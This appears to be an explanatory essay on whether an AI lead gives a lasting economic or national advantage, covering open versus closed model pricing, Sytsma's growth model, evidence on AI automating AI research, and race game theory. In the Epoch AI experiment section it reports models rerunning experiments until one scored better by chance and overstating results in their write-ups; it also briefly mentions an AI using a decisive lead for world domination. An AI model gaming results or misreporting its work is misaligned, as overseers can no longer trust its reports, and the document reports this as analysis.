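Interconnects, a newsletter that follows open models, describes a market in which many customers still pay for the most capable model, but the cost of a task falls steeply once an open model can do it. In this account, companies with closed models keep their premium by finding more valuable tasks that only their models can handle. AISI's tests give an idea of the price difference between closed and open models. On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 a task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents.

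In such a market, a company can stay ahead and still lose money. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to develop and earns $300 million a month until an open model can do the same work, and nothing after that. With a four-month lead the company makes $200 million, but with a three-month lead it loses $100 million and still has to pay for the next model.

Followers have to pay for their next models too, but other companies can host Kimi K3 and collect the customers' fees. Interconnects sees the long-term contest between open and closed models as more about economics than ability. If open-weight developers can't raise enough money to keep training, the leaders will have longer to profit from each advance.

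Corrigan expects the market to become less competitive, because developing AI is expensive and large technology companies already control so much of what it requires. That would hurt start-ups, but it wouldn't show that going first had been an advantage. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta have their data centres and distribution because of businesses they built before the current AI boom, so they look more like the well-resourced followers that Lieberman and Montgomery described. Corrigan also acknowledges that DeepSeek's models rivalled American ones in performance and were more competitive on price. A cheaper rival can benefit even customers who never use it, because it limits what the leader can charge.

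### Does a lead make a country more powerful?

A company may protect its profits in ways that harm its country. In Corrigan's example, AT&T's Bell Labs invented the answering machine and the speakerphone, but AT&T kept both off the market for fear of damaging its telephone business. In 1956 an antitrust settlement made AT&T license its patents without charge, and follow-on innovation outside telecommunications rose by 15%. Corrigan wants the government to promote competition in AI partly for this reason. Corrigan also cites research suggesting that too much competition can discourage innovation, because rivals copy a new product before its inventor has earned much from it.

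In *National Power After AI* (CSET, 2021), Matthew Daniels and Ben Chang argue that major innovations change which assets make a country powerful. Coal, for instance, became much more important to navies when they moved from sail to steam. A country that leads by today's measures could have built up the wrong strengths, much as a pioneering firm can acquire the wrong resources.

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that the decisive factor is how widely a country uses a new technology. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he studies general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computing, which raise productivity in many industries but take decades to spread. Germany led in chemistry in the late nineteenth century, but the United States became the leading economic power. It had trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers, who spread new manufacturing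 methods from one industry to another. Japan took the lead in important electronics markets in the 1980s but didn't overtake the United States, which put computers to wider use. *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025), published by the policy research institute RAND, likewise treats adoption across the economy as the race that matters.

If Ding is right, a three-month lag matters little, since most businesses take far longer to reorganise around a new tool. A follower can even use the leader's models, or free ones, throughout its economy. It is less clear which country this favours. Imbrie and colleagues thought in 2020 that China excelled at commercial applications, but Ding has argued that China is worse at spreading technology through its economy than at producing it.

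Those who care most about the frontier can reply that adoption also needs computing power, and America has most of it. Moonshot, for example, had to turn away willing customers. A short lead may also decide a contest that leaves no time to catch up, such as one between cyberattackers and defenders. Ding's side can point out that chips and models do little for a country whose businesses and public services don't know how to use them.

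Ding's cases unfolded over decades, which gave followers time to learn. People who expect AI to speed up its own development doubt that followers will have that much time.

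## When could an AI lead become permanent?

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead in technology and other strengths large enough for its holder "to achieve complete world domination". An AI system or the people controlling one could use such a lead to stop everyone else from catching up.

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND report, examines whether economic growth could make a lead permanent without conquest. The report concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all human cognitive work. A decisive economic advantage is a lead that economic feedback keeps widening until the follower can't realistically restore the balance. A country can be far ahead without having one if its lead shrinks every year. Sytsma uses "first-mover advantage" only for the temporary head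 start.

### The model

Sytsma's model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and tracks three gaps between them. The technology gap is the difference in how good their AI is, the deployment gap is the difference in how much work AI does in their economies, and the hardware gap is the difference in their capacity to run it. Each gap is the natural logarithm of a ratio, so 0 means that the blocs are level, 0.69 that the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 that it has a hundred times as much. The gaps change each year as follows:

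$$\dot{\Delta x} = \phi + \lambda_x\,\Delta x + \beta\,\min(\Delta z, \Delta h)$$

$$\dot{\Delta z} = \xi + \rho\,\Delta x + \lambda_z\,\Delta z - \tau\,\max(\Delta z - \Delta h,\ 0)$$

$$\dot{\Delta h} = \psi + \mu\,\Delta y + \lambda_h\,\Delta h$$

Here Δ*x* is the technology gap, Δ*z* the deployment gap, Δ*h* the hardware gap and Δ*y* the gap in income per person. A dot means the yearly rate of change. If investment responds quickly to productivity, Δ*y* equals Δ*x* + Δ*z*, or Δ*x* + Δ*h* when hardware is scarce.

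| Symbol | Meaning | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| φ, ξ, ψ | The leader's temporary head start in technology, deployment and hardware | 0 to 1 each |
| λₓ | The technology gap's effect on its own growth: negative if knowledge spreads to the follower, positive if better AI helps the leader build still better AI | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λ_z | How fast the deployment gap closes by itself | −0.36 to −0.09 |
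| λ_h | How fast the hardware gap closes by itself | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | How much using AI improves the technology | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better technology increases the use of AI | 0 to 1 |
| τ | How strongly scarce hardware holds back deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| μ | How strongly higher income increases investment in hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |

The first equation has a "min" because a bloc learns only from AI that it has the hardware to run. The last term of the second equation slows deployment when deployment exceeds what the hardware can run. Once the head start has faded, φ, ξ and ψ are zero, and the remaining terms determine whether the gaps close or widen.

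### Three ways for a gap to grow

The simplest way for a lead to become permanent is self-improvement. If λₓ is positive, the leader uses its better AI to build better AI, and the technology gap grows by itself. Sytsma calls this an intelligence explosion, though in the model even a slow version leads to divergence. At λₓ = 0.1, the gap would double in about seven years from this effect alone. The gap is the logarithm of the ratio between the leader's technology and the follower's, so doubling the gap squares the ratio. A leader whose technology was twice as good as the follower's would then have technology four times as good.

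A gap can also grow while knowledge is spreading to the follower. When a bloc uses AI widely, it learns from the experience and improves the technology, which lets it use AI more widely still. Sytsma calls this loop the development flywheel. With plenty of hardware, it widens the gap if

$$\beta\rho > \lambda_x\lambda_z$$

The left side is the strength of the loop, and the right side is the strength of the forces that close the two gaps. In Sytsma's flywheel example, β and ρ are both 0.9, and λₓ and λ_z are both −0.2. The gap grows because the left side, 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, is larger than the right side, (−0.2) × (−0.2) = 0.04.

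Before long the leader in this example runs short of hardware. It can then keep pulling away only by spending its extra income on more, which is the third route. The condition becomes

$$\beta\mu > \lambda_x(\lambda_h + \mu)$$

The example sets μ at 0.1 and λ_h at −0.2, so 0.09 exceeds 0.02 and the gap still grows. Solving the equations gives an eventual growth rate for the gap of about 15% a year, compared with 70% if hardware were unlimited.

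But 0.1 is the top of the range for μ. Sytsma equates it with putting 10% of a country's GDP into AI infrastructure every year, a wartime effort. With the other numbers unchanged, the gap would close if μ were below about 0.036, equivalent to 3.6% of GDP. Sytsma puts global cloud infrastructure spending in late 2025 at a few tenths of a percent of GDP.

Another of Sytsma's examples, the "stable gap", has weaker feedback. All three λs are −0.15, β is 0.2, ρ is 0.4 and μ is 0.05. With plenty of hardware the gap would grow, because 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 exceeds 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225. Only scarce hardware keeps it from growing, because 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 is less than 0.15 × 0.10 = 0.015. If the leader invested a little more, with μ at 0.07, the gap would grow even with scarce hardware, because 0.2 × 0.07 = 0.014 exceeds 0.15 × 0.08 = 0.012.

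Under the same equations, the gap takes about 32 years to halve even at 0.05, so a lead can last for a generation without being decisive in Sytsma's sense.

### What happened in 4,000 simulations

Nobody knows the true values of most of these parameters, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, choosing values at random from the ranges in the table, with every value in a range equally likely. Some ranges are based on history. For example, the range for how fast deployment gaps close is based on the spread of smartphones. β and ρ had no precedent, so Sytsma used ranges from no effect to a very strong one.

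About 21% of the runs converged. In another 28%, the forces of divergence were stronger, but after 20 years the leader's income was only about 30% higher than the follower's on average. In the remaining 2,024 runs, about half of the total, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. To get that far ahead from a level start, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower throughout. Self-improving AI was present in 1,942 of these runs. Reinvestment in hardware drove 80 of the others, and the flywheel alone drove the last two.

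The blocs converged in about a fifth of the runs, whether the head start lasted three months or two years. But a longer head start made extreme gaps more common. When investment responded quickly, the share of runs reaching a 100-fold gap rose from 46% with a three-month head start to 62% with a two-year one.

Sytsma then tested what the follower could do once the leader's income was five times its own. In "full-stack denial", the follower restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and makes it harder for the leader to expand its hardware. In "ecosystem containment", it limits the use of the leader's AI in other countries. These are the percentages of runs in which the strongest version of each policy prevented a 100-fold gap by year 20:

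| Policy | With self-improving AI | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. The runs with self-improving AI fit this conclusion better than the others, but even in those runs, strong denial at an early stage prevented only about a quarter of the 100-fold gaps. In the runs without self-improvement, force mattered a great deal. Strong denial at the five-fold gap worked in 93% of cases, compared with 30% for weak denial.

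The follower may also be unable to carry out such a policy. Full-stack denial resembles the export controls that the United States now imposes on China, but in the model the follower imposes them on the leader. If the United States is the leader, China would have to keep it short of chips.

In a shorter summary, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma puts the median time to a 100-fold gap at about 10 years with self-improving AI and 14.5 years without it. The follower therefore has more time when AI is not self-improving, which is also when its policies work better.

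### How much depends on one parameter

The finding that half the runs ended in a 100-fold gap depends heavily on the range chosen for λₓ. All values from −0.30 to 0.50 are equally likely, so about 62.5% of the runs, or 2,500, assume self-improving AI from the start. Sytsma does not report separate rates for runs with and without self-improvement, but they can be calculated from the published figures. About 78% of the runs with self-improvement reached the 100-fold gap (1,942 of roughly 2,500), compared with about 5% of the rest (82 of roughly 1,500).

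The 50% figure depends on the assumed chance that AI progress will feed on itself in this way. Someone who puts that chance at 10% but accepts the rest of the model should expect a 100-fold gap in about 13% of cases. The simulations are good evidence that self-improvement would matter enormously, but not that it will happen.

The top of the range for λₓ comes from a short calculation. Sytsma took an estimate by Eth and Davidson that better software adds as much to AI as doubling its computing power every six months, which is a growth rate of about 1.4 a year in logarithms. Automating AI research might make this progress about four times as fast. Sytsma then assumed that half of software progress matters for the wider economy, and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader after rivals have copied the rest:

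$$0.25 \times 0.5 \times (4 - 1) \times 1.4 \approx 0.53$$

This result, which Sytsma rounds down to 0.5, assumes that only the leader automates its research. If a tenth of the speed-up stayed with the leader instead of a quarter, the result would be 0.21. The model also multiplies this number by the size of the technology gap, although the calculation gives a fixed amount to add to the gap each year. Once the leader's technology is more than about 2.7 times as good as the follower's, the gap therefore grows faster in the model than the estimate implies.

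Sytsma acknowledges that the equations are linear with constant parameters. In reality, a follower might catch up faster when it is further behind, because it has more to copy. Sytsma notes that allowing for this would make divergence less common and could turn an endlessly growing gap into a very large but finite one.

The model also treats AI as a perfect substitute for human labour, so a shortage of people never limits the value of adding more AI. Without this assumption, a bloc might still gain a decisive advantage, but extra AI would add less to income for as long as human workers mattered. The model leaves out trade between the blocs, which might make a follower richer by letting it buy the leader's AI services. It also assumes that AI does what its operators intend, but a leader that lost control of its AI might lose its advantage as well.

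### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Anthropic estimated in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from general instructions while people supervised. Claude did none of the work entirely by itself, but it was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of it. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, and Claude models judged how much of the work Claude had done, so errors in their judgment could affect the estimate.

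AI's share of the work is also different from the gain in speed. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the other 74% at their old pace, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast. To make it four times as fast, AI would have to do 75% of the work instantly. The real effect could be larger than 1.35 times, since Claude also helps people with much of the remaining work, or smaller, since checking its work takes time. METR examined the evidence inside Anthropic and found that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Researchers at both organizations were very uncertain how to interpret it.

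Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, report an experiment by Epoch AI on whether AI can make a research discovery from start to finish. Two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each had 3,000 hours of AI chip time to invent a better way of training a model after its initial training. Epoch AI compared the results with a method that people had recently published, in which a model teaches itself from its past mistakes. Neither of the two models had seen this method.

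Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, adjusted for how much it slowed training, and seemed to be copied from earlier methods. Fable 5 made no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until one scored better by chance, and they overstated their results in their write-ups. Newer models that probably knew the human method from their training data did better but still did not match it. The models had trouble both coming up with ideas and carrying them out.

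This was a single task, and Owen and Bye call recent progress exceptionally fast. Still, the two pieces of evidence are consistent, because AI can do a growing share of the work in a laboratory where people choose the problems and check the results, and still be poor at making discoveries alone. Neither measures λₓ, which depends on how much faster the leader's research becomes than the follower's.

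Suppose a follower is three months behind, and automation makes the leader's research four times as fast. Three months later, the follower automates its own research and gets the same gain. By then, the leader has made twelve months of progress at the old pace, and the follower has made three. The gap has widened from three months of old-pace progress to twelve, but it then stops growing, and the follower is still three months behind in calendar time.

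Each new acceleration would widen the capability gap again, so a three-month delay could be a serious disadvantage when progress is rapid. But to extend its lead in months as well, the leader has to keep the gain to itself. That is hard for a company that sells the AI its researchers use, and open-weight developers have so far followed within months. If the company stopped selling its best models, it would lose the income that pays for hardware in Sytsma's third route.

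### Racing for a lead that may not last

Governments have to act before anyone can settle this question, and their beliefs about it can create danger. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model the choice as a game in another RAND report, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Two countries each choose a cautious pace or a faster one that gives less attention to safety. Exactly one of them builds AGI and receives a benefit *A*, while the other receives *B*.

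If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both pay a cost *c*, which stands for dangers such as misuse, war or loss of control over the AI. A country gains by accelerating while the other is cautious if

$$(0.5 - x)(A - B) > c$$

If *A* = 100, *B* = 40, *x* = 0.2 and *c* = 10 (invented numbers), the left side is 18, so the condition holds. If both countries are cautious, each can expect 70. A country that accelerates alone can expect 78 and leaves the other with 42, so both accelerate and each can expect 60. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does what is best for itself and both end up worse off than if both had been cautious.

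If *c* is 30, accelerating alone brings only 58, so a country that trusts the other to be cautious will be cautious too. But if it expects the other to accelerate, it will also accelerate, because it will suffer the loss anyway. Abraham and colleagues therefore stress verification, meaning ways for each country to check what the other is doing.

They also consider a longer race in which AGI might arrive in any round and countries profit from ordinary AI until it does. Caution is harder to sustain when AGI seems close. In the example with *c* = 10, if countries fix their pace at the start and AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, cautious development has to earn only about 0.9 more per round than accelerating alone. With a 50% chance, it has to earn 8 more per round.

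Abraham and colleagues assume that being first is an advantage, and their result depends on how large that advantage is. Suppose the difference of 60 between *A* and *B* comes from a benefit of 6 a year that lasts forever, valued at a 10% rate of return. If the lead lasted only three years, it would be worth about 15, and the left side of the condition would fall from 18 to 4.5, which is less than the cost of 10. The prisoner's dilemma would then disappear. If followers did better than leaders, as Abraham and colleagues acknowledge they might, neither country would gain by accelerating, whatever the other did.

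A false belief that an AI lead would be permanent could start a race that neither country would otherwise want. It could also start a war, since a government that expects to fall behind forever has a reason to sabotage or attack its rival first.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose that the United States prepare to withstand a rival's advance in AI without having to strike first, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. It would make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter AI-enabled weapons that may change quickly. The proposal draws on developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry.

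Resilience suits a government that cannot know whether leads will last, because it is useful in both cases. But it would not stop an income gap like Sytsma's from widening. A country that fell behind would still have to build hardware and put AI to use, and even that might not be enough if the leader's AI were improving itself.
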